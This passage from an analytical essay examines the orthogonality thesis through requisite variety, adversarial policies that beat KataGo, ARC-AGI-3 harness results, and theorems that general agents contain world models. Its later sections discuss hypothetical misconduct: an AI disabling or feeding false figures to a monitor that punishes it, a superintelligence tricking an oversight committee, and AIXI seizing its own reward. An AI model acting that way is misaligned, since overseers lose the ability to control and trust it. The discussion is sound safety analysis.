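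Every rule for choosing among the three responses leaves at least four possible final positions. Each response moves the twelve starting positions to twelve different places, so it can bring only one of them to any given place. Three responses can therefore bring at most three starting positions to the same place, and twelve divided by three is four. Ashby summarised this principle as "only variety can destroy variety". A machine with twelve responses, one for each hour, could return the hand to twelve every morning.

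*The Law of Requisite Variety* gives the general form, with variety measured on a logarithmic scale:

V(E) ≥ V(D) − V(R) − K.

Here V(D) is the variety of the disturbances, V(R) the variety of the system's responses, and V(E) the variety of the outcomes that remain. K is buffering, which reduces variety before the system acts. Twelve disturbances have a variety of about 3.58 bits, and three responses have about 1.58 bits. The difference is 2 bits, or four outcomes. If the dial is so stiff that the hand stops only at even hours, this buffering removes one bit, and the same three responses can keep the hand to two positions.

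Francis Heylighen adds in *The Law of Requisite Knowledge* that a system with many responses must also be able to select the right one, and that this gets harder as the number of responses grows. A machine that chose at random among twelve responses would return the hand to twelve on only about one morning in twelve.

However, a fixed table can make the selection with only twelve rows, each pairing an hour with the turn that corrects it. The law therefore requires varied behaviour but not learning, and a rigid machine can satisfy it as long as every disturbance is in its table. If someone replaced the dial with a twenty-four-hour one, the table would often give the wrong turn.

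How much flexibility a system needs depends on how varied its environment is, how much of that variety buffering absorbs, and how exact the result has to be. Suppose a disturbance can leave the hand of a dial at any of twelve positions, and a system has to return it to twelve. The system needs twelve responses, but three would do if any of the four positions from twelve to three were good enough. Returning the hand to seven instead of twelve would still take twelve responses. This fits the no-extra-difficulty claim, which holds that pursuing an arbitrary goal adds no difficulty beyond that of achieving it, although a dial is a very simple case.

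A rigid system can excel in an environment that is stable or that people control. A welding robot on a car assembly line can repeat the same movements thousands of times because clamps hold each car body in the same place. Trains need no steering because engineers laid rails. In such cases people have limited the situations the machine faces to ones it can handle, and they usually stay nearby to deal with breakdowns. An opponent, by contrast, searches for a situation the machine can't handle.

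### Opponents trained to beat KataGo

In the board game Go, two players place stones on a grid to surround territory, and they can capture each other's stones by surrounding them. KataGo is a Go program that plays far better than any human. It uses a neural network to evaluate positions and also searches ahead. The number of "visits" measures how much it searches before each move. With one visit it relies on the network alone, and with more visits it usually plays better.

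Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained another program solely to beat KataGo. KataGo's network stayed frozen during the training, so the attacker could play the same opponent repeatedly and keep whatever worked. Its best method, which doesn't rely on general skill at Go, is to get KataGo to form a ring of stones around one of the attacker's groups. KataGo plays as if the ring were safe until the attacker has surrounded the ring and KataGo can no longer save it.

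This "cyclic" attack won all 1,048 games against the latest KataGo network when KataGo had one visit per move. When KataGo had 4,096 visits, the attack still won 973 of 1,000 games. It also won all 50 games against a different KataGo network with 200 visits.

KataGo's developer responded with adversarial training, adding positions from such attacks to the network's training data. At first this seemed to work. Against a network released in May 2023, the original attacker won only 118 of 2,000 games when KataGo had one visit per move, and none of 400 when it had 600 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further, and it beat the updated network too, including one game in which KataGo had 100,000 visits per move. The attacker still used a ring, but in the middle of one side of the board instead of in a corner. An earlier trick, which got KataGo to pass too soon, had been much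 easier to deal with because the researchers could patch it by hand.

*Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports further attacks on KataGo. The developer had added positions from two more attackers to the training data in February 2024. The researchers again trained one of their existing attackers further, and it won 56 per cent of its games against a KataGo network from May 2024 that had 65,536 visits per move, this time using a larger, oblong ring. The win rate was lower than against networks without adversarial training, and the researchers take this as a sign that such training makes attacks harder and may reduce their range. They also tested other defences, including repeated rounds of attack and retraining and a different type of network, and newly trained attackers beat those too. These results concern networks from 2024, and later ones may be better defended.

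Unlike Block's machine, KataGo is flexible about means. It meets new positions in almost every game and usually finds excellent moves in them. But it was rigid about these rings. A human professional who lost several games in the same strange way would probably look for the reason. KataGo lost more than a thousand in a row because its frozen network carried nothing over from one game to the next. Its developer noticed the problem and changed the training. If we count the developer as part of the system, the system did adapt, but slowly, and each repair left it vulnerable to another version of the same attack.

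### Learning an unfamiliar game

ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a system can do for itself some of what KataGo's developer had to do for KataGo. The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that Chollet co-founded, describes this set of video games in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys, click on a cell, or both. The player has to find out by playing what the keys do and how to win. The games avoid words, numbers and familiar symbols, and rely on basic ideas such as objects, symmetry and gravity. Later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones.

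The designers tried to make every game different. They checked whether one program could solve two games and be no more than half as long as two separate programs combined. If it could, the games were probably too similar. They also wanted levels that random play would solve no more than once in 10,000 attempts.

The score measures how efficiently the player learns. For each level, the Foundation takes the number of actions needed by a middling performer among the people who completed it, divides it by the number the AI took, and squares the result. If the human took 10 actions and the AI took 100, the AI gets (10/100)², or 1 per cent, for that level. A very low score can therefore come from slow progress as well as from failure.

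The Foundation says that humans can solve 100 per cent of the games. A game qualified if at least two of the ten members of the public who tried it finished every level, so the figure doesn't mean that every person can solve every game. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester scored 48 per cent on the public games.

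When the Foundation released the test in March 2026, the best score by a leading AI model was 0.50 per cent, from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The next models, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, scored 0.43 and 0.18 per cent. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 records of their moves and reasoning, and found cases in which a model gave up a correct idea or stuck to a wrong one. One common failure was to understand the immediate effect of an action but misunderstand how the game as a whole worked.

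These scores depend partly on the harness, the software that connects a model to a task and controls what information it receives. The Foundation hired researchers to build harnesses around three of the public games, then tried them on the others. A harness built at Duke University raised Opus 4.6's score on a variant of one game from 0.0 to 97.1 per cent. On another game, the model scored 0.0 per cent both with and without the harness. The harness contained strategies that people had worked out, and these helped only where they fitted the game. In Block's terms, some of the intelligence shown belonged to the people who built the harness.

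OpenAI instead changed the settings so that GPT-5.6 Sol, its model at the time, kept its private reasoning and summarised old material. OpenAI had found that the official harness discarded this reasoning after every action, so the model could see its past moves and some brief notes but had to work out the game afresh each turn. The harness also deleted the oldest messages once the record got too long. With the new settings, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and it produced about a sixth as much text. OpenAI had an interest in showing its model at its best, but according to The Decoder, Chollet agreed that general-purpose settings are fair if they were not made for the test and are open to all users.

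In September 2026 ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported results for OpenAI's next flagship model under two harnesses. The Standard harness lets the model select notes to carry forward. The Provider Adapter preserves the model's reasoning from one request to the next and compresses long records. The best scores were 62.7 per cent with the Standard harness and 99.9 per cent with the adapter, both on the semi-private games, which ARC Prize doesn't publish and which are harder than the public ones.

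| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The same model produced both columns, so the difference between them comes from how much of its own earlier thinking it retained, not from its weights. Extra reasoning raised its score by 24 percentage points when it had only its notes, but made almost no difference when it had a fuller memory. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* highlights Astra's score of 96.7 per cent in the adapter, listed in ARC Prize's full table, which it reached even with its reasoning effort set to none.

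A good deal of Astra's adaptability depends on the record it builds up during a game. Its weights stay fixed, and it behaves differently on the fiftieth move because it has the first forty-nine to draw on. When the harness discards part of that record, the system becomes more rigid, although the model itself hasn't changed. But the harness doesn't explain all of Astra's success. GPT-5.6 Sol also had retained reasoning and summaries when it scored 38.3 per cent on the easier public games. TNW points out that the fair comparison is under the Standard harness, where Sol scored 7.8 per cent and Astra 62.7 per cent. Astra made better use of whatever record it had. ARC Prize observed that Astra wrote down how each game worked as logical rules and made up its own shorthand to keep track of play.

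Critics have questioned how much these scores show. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* describes the adapter as proprietary software that rival developers can't use, while TNW says it relies on documented features that any developer can call. Both may be right, since developers can use those features, but only with OpenAI's models. This makes it harder to compare companies, but it matters less to whether a machine can learn an unfamiliar game, because the adapter contains no advice about the games.

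A more serious worry is that OpenAI may have trained Astra on huge numbers of games like the ones in ARC-AGI-3, in which case some of the adapting took place before the test began. The Foundation suspects that developers' models were trained on so many puzzles like those in its earlier tests that they hardly needed to adapt. Google's Gemini 3, for instance, received those puzzles as grids of numbers, and it named the right colours although the prompt didn't explain which colour each number stood for. The Foundation made ARC-AGI-3's private games different from the public ones, which reduces the risk of this happening again but can't remove it.

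ARC Prize called Astra a step change in capability but declined to call it artificial general intelligence. The games are small, they have definite endings, and the same action in the same state always has the same effect. In Ashby's terms, they contain far less variety than the world outside. Newer models, including GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, appear in a November 2026 ranking, IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026). That ranking is based on users' votes and doesn't cover ARC-AGI-3, so 62.7 per cent may no longer be the best score with the Standard harness.

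The Foundation lists "goal-setting" among the abilities it tests, and describes it as identifying "interesting or desirable future states without explicit instructions". However, the prompt it gave every model at launch included the sentence "Your goal is to win." The models had to discover what counted as winning in each game, but that meant learning how the game works rather than choosing their own goals.

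### Do rare failures matter?

One could reply that none of these failures shows a lack of capability. KataGo still beats every human who plays it in the ordinary way. People have blind spots too, and we still consider them capable, even though visual illusions fool nearly everyone and con artists fool some very clever people.

This reply is largely right. Capability is always relative to a range of situations, and a rare situation has little effect on the average. Suppose KataGo wins every game against ordinary opponents but only 2.7 per cent of its games against the cyclic attack, as it did with 4,096 visits. If one opponent in a thousand uses the attack, KataGo still wins about 99.9 per cent of its games, which most people would rightly call superhuman.

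The average is a poor guide, however, when someone else can choose the situation. An opponent who knows the attack will use it every time, and then the relevant figure is 2.7 per cent. The average can also mislead when a single failure would be disastrous. A system with a 99.9 per cent chance of getting through any one day safely has only about a 37 per cent chance of getting through a thousand, if the days are independent. Rare situations can also become common, as when next year's car may not fit a welding robot's clamps.

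The debate about the orthogonality thesis mostly concerns systems that would act in the wider world, among people who might try to stop them. Nobody can list every situation such a system would face, and its opponents could search for its weaknesses as Wang and colleagues' attacker did. Critics of the thesis therefore have good reason to say that such wide-ranging capability would take a lot of flexibility. But KataGo still aimed to win after retraining, and so did Astra with a better memory. The changes affected only how KataGo defended its rings and how quickly Astra learned a game.

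## What must an agent contain to do well at many different goals?

An agent that is flexible about tasks must cope with changes of goal, which KataGo and Astra did not face in their games. Legg and Hutter's measure tests an agent in many environments, but the theorems in this section mostly keep the environment fixed and vary the goal. These theorems show that an agent that does well enough at enough goals must contain accurate information about how its environment works.

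### A map and a list of moves

Suppose a town has five places: a depot, a square, a mill, a hospital and a beach. Roads join the depot to the square, the square to the hospital and the mill, and the mill to the hospital and the beach. An ambulance could find its way to the hospital by storing this map and searching it for the shortest route. A system that works like this is called a planner.

The ambulance could instead use a policy that gives its next move directly. If it only ever goes to the hospital, the policy can be a list with one move for each place. Training by trial and error could produce the list without anyone drawing a map.

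| Place | Stored move (for the hospital) | Correct move for the beach |
|---|---|---|
| Depot | Go to the square | Go to the square |
| Square | Go to the hospital | Go to the mill |
| Mill | Go to the hospital | Go to the beach |
| Hospital | Stay | Go to the mill |
| Beach | Go to the mill | Stay |

If the destination changes to the beach, the planner searches the same map again and finds the route from the depot through the square and the mill. The stored list is now right only at the depot, and an ambulance that follows it will still end up at the hospital. If the roads run both ways, reading the list backwards gives a route to the beach through the hospital, but not the short cut from the square to the mill, because no shortest route to the hospital uses that road.

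Now suppose the ambulance has five lists, one for each destination. It is now a goal-conditioned agent, meaning that its actions depend on both its situation and a goal that someone supplies. Together the five lists contain the whole map. For example, the list for the mill includes a move from the square straight to the mill, so there must be a road between them. Anyone who could ask the ambulance about every destination could draw the map, even though the ambulance never consults one.

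### The world-model theorem

Researchers have long disagreed about whether intelligent behaviour requires a model of the world. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that the world is its own best model, so a machine can manage by reacting to what it senses. But Ashby and Roger Conant had published a theorem in 1970 that supposedly showed that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) points out that the theorem shows much less. Under strong assumptions, a regulator that makes its environment as predictable as possible must respond in a fixed way to each state. But it might respond in the same way to every state, so it need not be a model of its environment.

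Richens and colleagues prove a result closer to what the 1970 theorem was supposed to show. They assume an environment with a finite number of states and at least two actions. The agent always sees which state it is in and can get from any state to any other. The chance of each next state depends only on the present state and the action, and these chances never change.

The simplest goals are to reach a certain state now, at the next step, or eventually. Longer goals are sequences of these, and a composite goal can be met by completing any one of several sequences. For instance, a maintenance robot might have to either repair a machine by following a set series of steps or find an engineer and raise the alarm. The depth of a goal is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence.

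The agent doesn't have to be perfect. For every goal up to depth n, it must satisfy

P(success) ≥ (1 − δ) × the best possible P(success).

This is a regret bound, a limit on how far the agent can fall short of the best possible agent. If the best possible robot would succeed 80 per cent of the time and δ is 0.25, this robot must succeed at least 60 per cent of the time.

The theorem is that the choices of any such agent determine an estimate of every transition probability in the environment, and that for n greater than 1 the error satisfies

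|P̂ − P| ≤ √[ 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ].

- P is the true probability that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state.
- P̂ is the estimate of P that an observer can recover from the agent's choices.
- n is the greatest depth of goal for which the regret bound holds.
- δ is the agent's maximum failure rate relative to the best possible agent.

The recovered model gets more accurate as the agent gets better at its goals or can handle deeper ones, meaning goals with more sub-goals. Even an agent that often fails can yield an accurate model if it can handle deep enough goals. Suppose an agent achieves only a tenth of the best possible success rate on every goal with up to 20,001 sub-goals. If a transition has a true probability of 0.7, the agent's choices still determine that probability to within about 0.015.

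### Reading a probability from a choice

In the proof, an observer offers the agent pairs of alternatives and watches which it goes for. Suppose a delivery robot has to get through a door with a sticky latch, which opens on 70 per cent of pushes. The observer doesn't know this figure. The observer gives the robot a composite goal with two alternatives:

- beep, then push the door ten times and get through at most k times
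- flash a light, then push the door ten times and get through more than k times.

After each push the robot returns to the door and tries again. It can't influence the latch, so the only decision that matters is whether to beep or flash at the start. The number of successes X follows the binomial distribution, so the chance of at most k successes is

P(X ≤ k) = Σ C(10, r) × 0.7^r × 0.3^(10−r), summed from r = 0 to k,

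where C(10, r) is the number of ways to arrange r successes among ten pushes.

| k | Chance of at most k | Chance of more than k | Best first move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.150 | 0.850 | Flash |
| 6 | 0.350 | 0.650 | Flash |
| 7 | 0.617 | 0.383 | Beep |
| 8 | 0.851 | 0.149 | Beep |

As the observer raises k, an optimal robot switches from flashing to beeping when k reaches 7. The observer subtracts a half from 7 and divides by the number of trials, 10, to get an estimate of 0.65. With 100 trials, the robot would switch at 70, and the estimate would be 0.695. By repeating this for every combination of state, action and next state, the observer can recover the whole environment.

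A less than perfect robot can switch only slightly too early or too late. If δ is 0.2, it must still switch at 7, because flashing there would succeed with probability 0.383, which is less than 80 per cent of 0.617. If δ is 0.5, it may switch anywhere from 6 to 8, so the estimate could be from 0.55 to 0.75. Each trial counts as two sub-goals and the opening signal as another, so ten trials correspond to a depth of 21. At that depth, the theorem's bound on the error in an optimal agent's estimate is about 0.145.

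The method reveals much less about rare events. If the door opened on fewer than about 6.7 per cent of pushes, an optimal robot would beep at every value of k. It would give the same answers for a door that opens once in twenty pushes as for one that opens once in a thousand, so it could be perfect at all these goals without distinguishing the two. Richens and colleagues conclude that agents with limited skill or limited depth need not learn improbable transitions. A system can therefore be competent at a wide range of goals without knowing about unusual situations that an opponent could exploit.

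Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the procedure in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, using agents trained on between 500 and 10,000 steps of random movement. With a maximum goal depth of 50, the average error in the recovered probabilities was 0.157 for the agents with the least training and 0.034 for those with the most. The procedure worked fairly well even though every agent failed completely at some goals and so did not meet the theorem's condition. However, each agent planned with an explicit model that it had learned, which the procedure could not access. The experiment therefore shows that the procedure can recover an existing model, but it doesn't test whether agents trained without an explicit model acquire one.

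### Agents that escape the theorem

An agent that pursues only one-step goals doesn't need a model of this kind. Suppose a robot in front of two doors wants to be outside after its next move. It should push the door that is more likely to open, which is the same door whether the two open 70 and 20 per cent of the time or 90 and 80 per cent. Richens and colleagues prove that even if an agent is optimal for every such goal, its behaviour may not narrow down any single probability.

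An agent with a single goal can also manage with less information, as the hospital list does. Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, calculate how much an agent's policy reveals about its environment when the agent maximises one reward function. The environment has n states and m actions, and the policy assigns one action to each state, so there are m^n possible policies. If all possible environments are equally likely to begin with, each policy is optimal in an equal share of them. Learning which policy is optimal therefore provides exactly n log₂ m bits of information about the environment. With 20 states and 5 actions, that is about 46 bits, whereas a full description of the environment takes 1,900 independent probabilities.

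The amount of information is the same for every reward function that doesn't reward all states equally. On these assumptions, an optimal policy for a strange goal carries as much information about the world as one for a sensible goal. This supports the no-extra-difficulty claim only weakly, because the result doesn't cover how hard it is to find the policy.

*Inverting the Bellman Equation* (2026) studies agents that estimate how much reward each action will bring, for more than one goal but not every possible goal. It works out how many goals, and which rewards, are enough for those estimates to fit only one model of the environment.

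A single goal can be broad, though. In the real world, a paperclip maximiser would have to achieve many instrumental goals in many different circumstances, which would probably take much the same knowledge as if someone had assigned it those goals separately.

It is also unclear how many real agents meet the theorem's condition. In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) consider agents that always make the same choice for a given state and goal. They prove that if such an agent is not optimal, then for any δ below 1, some sufficiently deep goal breaks the regret bound. Small flaws can compound when a goal has many steps. Suppose an agent takes a route that works 80 per cent of the time when another works 90 per cent of the time. It does 89 per cent as well as the best agent on one trip, but only 31 per cent as well on a goal that needs ten successful trips in a row.

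An imperfect agent of this kind therefore satisfies the condition only up to some depth, though this doesn't refute the theorem. Lu and colleagues propose assessing one transition at a time instead. An agent that shops online may have an accurate model of what the login button does and a very poor model of pages it never needs. I expect most real systems to have patchy knowledge like this, since nobody trains them equally on everything. For transitions where the agent performs well enough, Lu and colleagues prove an error bound with one term that shrinks roughly as 1/n and another that depends on δ. Their certification algorithm needs the true probability as an input, so it can check an agent against a known environment but can't be used to discover an unknown one.

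### Randomness, hidden states and simpler goals

In February 2026, Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extended the theorem in three directions.

Richens and colleagues assumed that the agent never chooses at random. Cifuentes allows random choices if δ is below one half. This limit is needed because a robot that tossed a coin to decide whether to beep or flash would succeed at least half as often as the best possible robot, yet an observer could learn nothing about the latch from its choices. If δ is below one half, the robot has to favour the likelier alternative whenever the difference in likelihood is large enough. An observer who knows how often the robot picks each alternative can then still estimate the probability, though less precisely.

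The theorem also holds if the agent can't tell which state it is in, because the test goals have no deadlines. A robot that wanders at random will eventually reach the door and push it ten times. It has to be right about the latch only when it chooses between beeping and flashing, and it may achieve its goal without knowing it. Cifuentes notes that penalising delay might make the result false.

The result also requires the goals to refer to the real state of the world. If the goals referred only to the robot's observations, and every state looked the same, the robot could be optimal without any information about the true probabilities. So I think this part of the extension shows less about agents with poor information than it first appears to.

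The improvement in the goals seems more important. Ten pushes can produce 1,024 sequences of success and failure, and each pair of alternatives in the original proof covers all of them. Cifuentes uses composite goals that contain only two sequences, such as a run of successes or a run of failures. With the same sticky latch, an optimal robot would choose three successes in a row (probability 0.343) over a single failure (0.3), but a single failure over four successes in a row (0.240). These two choices alone show that the latch opens between about 68 and 72 per cent of the time. With longer runs, the error shrinks in proportion to (log n)/n, faster than the 1/√n in the general bound of Richens and colleagues. An agent must therefore contain a model even if it is much less versatile than they assumed.

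All these agents receive their goal as an explicit input. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) studies agents that don't, and that must rely only on their own experience. Any information these agents have about the world must therefore be in their memory.

### What the agent need not have

The theorem shows that the policy contains the information in a world model, but not that the agent uses a model to plan. (The title of the conference version, *General agents need world models*, could suggest otherwise.) A huge table like the one in Block's machine, with a good first move for every pair of alternatives, would satisfy the theorem without planning. The proof does not rule out such a table, though it would be far too large for any rich environment.

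The model may also leave out what causes what. Suppose a robot presses a button, and then a lamp lights up and the room gets warm. The robot can plan to light the lamp or warm the room if it knows how likely the two results are, separately and together. It doesn't need to know whether the lamp heats the room or a heater lights the lamp. But if someone unscrews the bulb, the robot needs to know which is true to predict whether the button will still warm the room.

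In an earlier theorem, published in 2024, Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt showed that an agent that adapts to a wide enough range of such changes must have learned a causal model. Richens and colleagues combine the two theorems and conclude that adapting to changed environments requires strictly more knowledge than adapting to new goals. So an agent that is flexible about tasks may not be flexible enough to cope with a changed environment.

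### Why efficient systems may mix knowledge with goals

In the town example, the planner's map, search procedure and destination are separate, so anyone can change the destination without changing the rest. *Orthogonality is expensive*, a forum post, argues that we shouldn't expect capable AI systems to be so neatly divided. The post distinguishes orthogonality in design, where people could build a system for any goal, from orthogonality at runtime, where a single system could switch between arbitrary goals while operating. Its argument is only about orthogonality at runtime, which is an extreme form of flexibility about tasks.

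The post argues that planning afresh at every step takes a great deal of computation. Developers can avoid much of this by training a policy that goes straight from situation to action, as the hospital list does, but the policy is then specific to the objective that shaped it. A system trained to maximise one reward may not even store facts irrelevant to that reward, such as the existence of the road from the square to the mill. A system ready for any goal would have to keep all such facts, and it couldn't take shortcuts that work for only one goal. The post therefore predicts that most systems will be a compromise, with knowledge and objectives partly mixed, and suggests that this is already true of humans and powerful deep-learning systems.

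This seems right for specialists, but separate parts can save a generalist memory. In a town with 1,000 places and 1,500 roads, a planner needs to store only the 1,500 roads. A full set of lists would contain 999,000 moves, because each of the 1,000 destinations needs a move from each of the other 999 places. However, the planner has to search the map for every journey, while the lists give an answer at once. Which design is more efficient therefore depends on how many goals the system has to serve and whether memory or computation is scarcer. The post gives no measurements, so we can't tell from it which design is more efficient for real AI systems.

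One commenter objected that the orthogonality thesis is about what is possible, and I think the argument can't refute that possibility claim. The hospital list mixes knowledge with an objective as thoroughly as any system could, yet its designers could have produced a list for the beach instead. Mixing the two makes a goal hard to replace later, but it doesn't make it hard to build a system with an unusual goal from the start.

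The argument is stronger against the process orthogonality thesis, which treats building intelligence and instilling goals as separate processes. If one course of training does both, developers may not be able to change the objective without losing some of the skills. Another commenter suggested that a system trained to play games would learn to seek power more easily than to banter, and that the reverse would be true of a chatbot. This is plausible, but the commenter gave no evidence for it.

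### Knowledge that leaves the goal open

An agent that does well at a wide enough range of goals must therefore have knowledge that is usable for many goals. The theorem can't be used to work out which final goal the agent has, because the goals are among its premises. Richens and colleagues contrast it with planning, which derives a policy from a world model and a goal, and with inverse reinforcement learning, which derives a goal from a policy and a world model. Their theorem derives a world model from a policy and its goals.

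An observer who knows neither an agent's goal nor its world model can't generally recover both from its behaviour. *Math for AI safety* (2026) points out that the same behaviour is consistent with many pairings of a world model with a goal. A robot that pushes a door may want to reach the yard and believe the door leads there, or want to reach the cellar and believe the door leads to the cellar.

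The observer in the proof avoids this problem by assigning the goals and assuming that the robot pursues them competently. But the robot might pursue them for different reasons. It might have the final goal of doing whatever the observer asks, it might cooperate only because it expects the observer to recharge its battery afterwards, or it might have no final goal of its own. In each case it could beep and flash at the same values of k, and the observer would recover the same model of the door.

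## Does the ability to serve any goal show that any goal can be held?

A robot that does well at whatever goals an observer assigns must know a lot about its environment, but this doesn't tell us why it pursues them. Defenders of the orthogonality thesis nevertheless argue from this kind of flexibility to the independence of goals. Their argument has four steps:

1. A flexible enough agent can work out how to achieve almost any goal that someone gives it.
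2. How it works this out doesn't depend on why it is pursuing the goal.
3. An agent that wanted the same thing for its own sake could therefore work it out just as well.
4. So highly intelligent agents with almost any final goal can exist.

### Paperclips for pay

Yudkowsky's thought experiment about aliens who offer people a fortune for every paperclip is meant to show that reasoning doesn't depend on motive. People who accepted the offer would open mines, study metallurgy and lobby governments. They would also keep eating, because they couldn't make many paperclips while starving. They could plan all this without valuing paperclips for their own sake, so a machine that did value them that way could use the same plans.

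Yudkowsky connects this to David Hume's distinction between what is and what ought to be. How many paperclips a plan would produce is a question of fact, and so is which plan would produce the most. An agent could choose all its actions by answering such questions, without considering what it ought to do.

One objection is that a machine that cares only about paperclips would have no curiosity, so it would neglect subjects like electromagnetism and fall behind more inquisitive minds. Yudkowsky replies that anyone making this objection has noticed that studying electromagnetism leads to more paperclips. A machine at least as clever would notice this too and study the subject for that reason.

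This reply works better for an agent that already knows enough to judge what is worth learning than for a beginner, which may need to enjoy exploring before it can work out that exploring is useful. If so, any mind that learns from scratch might need some curiosity among its final goals. That would narrow the range of possible goals, but a mind could still be curious and want paperclips.

The people in the thought experiment also had values long before the aliens arrived, and those values shaped how they learned to think. The example shows that they don't need to love paperclips, but it doesn't show that a mind could acquire their abilities without any of their other values. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* objects that classical decision theory simply assumes a separation between knowledge and values, by using one set of variables for what an agent knows and an independent set for what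 it wants.

According to Dung in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, a critic would have to prove that an agent needs particular final goals to have, or to learn, certain problem-solving abilities. Evidence that evolved minds mix knowledge with values doesn't prove this, because other kinds of mind might not have to mix them.

### What a critic must accept

Armstrong tries to show how much a critic of the thesis has to believe. Suppose the critic claims that no highly intelligent agent could have a certain goal, G. Armstrong imagines a designer with unlimited intelligence and resources that wants to achieve G, and so tries to build an AI that could exist in our world and would pursue G as effectively as possible. No such designer could exist, but if it would succeed, a suitable design is possible, so the critic must say it would fail. The critic must also say that a human society would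 fail, even with a million years and a powerful motive, and that no training or evolutionary process could produce an efficient agent with goal G.

A careful critic can avoid some of these strong claims. The designer only wants G achieved, and its best tool might be an agent that wants something else and works for pay. Armstrong also says the critic must think a highly motivated society couldn't achieve G by its own efforts, which he finds contrary to everything we know about human nature. But a society that made paperclips under threat of destruction would serve that goal without having it as a final goal. Armstrong's informal test for having a goal doesn't distinguish what an agent wants for its own sake from what it does under threat.

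Armstrong suggests ways to close this gap. People held at gunpoint may work hard at whatever the gunman demands, and the threat doesn't change how clever they are. Armstrong proposes a similar arrangement within one machine, which would combine a capable AI that values its own survival above everything else with a simple monitor. The monitor measures progress towards G and punishes or erases the AI if there isn't enough. The machine as a whole would then pursue G. In a gentler version, the parts are like an employee and a company that pays wages. Armstrong thinks a humanlike employee would soon adopt the company's goal as its own, much as some hostages come to side with their captors.

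However, the threatened part would benefit from disabling the monitor or feeding it false figures, and the cleverer it is, the more likely it is to succeed. Armstrong acknowledges this limit for a similar proposal, in which a committee of human-level AIs oversees a superintelligence. The proposal fails if the superintelligence is capable enough to trick any committee, so it supports the thesis only for moderately superintelligent machines.

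Another of his examples separates serving a goal from holding it even more sharply. Suppose a superintelligence cares only about people, but would spend a day making paperclips in return for some great benefit to humanity. Its owners switch it off that evening without paying, and start a fresh copy the next morning. The paperclips pile up, although every copy cares only about people. Armstrong admits that such tricks may not work. (A superintelligence might well guess what its owners were up to.)

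His argument from oracles is better because nobody has to be threatened or deceived. An oracle is a superintelligent AI that accurately answers questions about the world, such as what a policy would lead to. If people could build one, they could connect it to a human-level AI whose final goal is to have as many lighthouses as possible. The human-level AI would ask the oracle how many lighthouses each of its options would produce and choose the one that would produce the most. Together they would make a superintelligent agent with that goal. Anyone who thinks such an agent is impossible must therefore think that nobody could build an oracle.

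How clever the human-level AI and the oracle would be together depends on which of them thinks of the options. A beginner at chess who could ask a perfect adviser about each of the thirty or so legal moves would play perfectly. But nobody can list every possible way to get lighthouses built, so a human-level AI might never consider the best ones unless the oracle suggested plans as well as judging them.

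Armstrong argues more generally that any superintelligence must be able to think of possible actions, predict their results and choose among them. A critic has to explain why a machine would lose this ability by using it to build lighthouses. Someone who expects every superintelligence to become moral might answer that the oracle would refuse to help with a pointless or harmful goal. But then nobody could build a superintelligence that answers every question accurately, a consequence Armstrong says the critic has to accept.

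### AIXI and its reward

Fox and Shulman (2010), in *Superintelligence does not imply benevolence*, consider three ways greater intelligence might make an agent kinder. The agent might find kindness useful, develop a lasting benevolent disposition, or come to value human welfare for its own sake. They argue that we can't count on any of these in a highly intelligent AI unless its designers deliberately cause them.

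AIXI, the theoretical agent derived from Hutter's work, is the standard example of a mind whose intelligence leaves its goal open. Armstrong says that agents of this kind work for whatever reward signal someone plugs in. Before each action, AIXI in effect gives every available action a score:

score = Σ w(μ) × R(μ), summed over every computable environment μ that fits its experience.

- w(μ) is the weight of the environment, which is greater for simpler ones.
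- R(μ) is the total reward AIXI can expect in that environment if it takes the action and plans as well as possible afterwards.

Suppose only two environments remain. In the first, with weight 0.7, button A makes a paperclip and button B grows a tomato. In the second, with weight 0.3, the buttons do the opposite. AIXI can press a button once. If it gets one unit of reward per paperclip, A scores 0.7 and B scores 0.3, so it presses A. If it gets the reward for tomatoes instead, the scores swap and it presses B. Its beliefs about the buttons and its method of choosing are the same in both cases.

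But AIXI maximizes only reward, and it would stop making paperclips if it found an easier way to get the same reward. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* says that AIXI "cannot be made to solve arbitrary tasks" because it eventually takes control of its own reward. So AIXI is a poor example of an agent that can hold any goal, although it can serve a great many.

Even so, an agent that cares only about a number is a counterexample to the view that every possible superintelligence must care about people. Theorists can also define idealised agents that care about the world itself. Yudkowsky points to formulas for agents that are larger than their environments and pursue any given goal, and for these agents the goal can be chosen freely.

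All these agents need unrealistic amounts of computing power. Yudkowsky (2015) compares AIXI to the perfect rolling sphere in physics problems. We can learn a lot about a real ball by studying a frictionless sphere, but not whether friction will stop it. Similarly, we can't learn from AIXI whether limits on memory and time make some goals harder to combine with intelligence than others.

*AGI Safety Literature Review* notes that models like AIXI assume an agent knows every logical consequence of its beliefs, whereas a real agent might have to bet on the fiftieth digit of pi before working it out. AIXI also isn't part of its environment, so it never has to decide whether to alter its own mind.

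Yudkowsky defends the step from ideal agents to real ones by citing research on "tiling" agents, which can reason about their successors and pass their goals on to them. By early 2017 researchers had described such agents that keep their goals even though they can examine themselves, and the specifications allowed any goal. But the computing time was roughly doubly exponential in the size of the statements the agents considered. If it were exactly 2^(2^n) steps for a statement of size n, a statement of size 10 would take about 10^308 steps.

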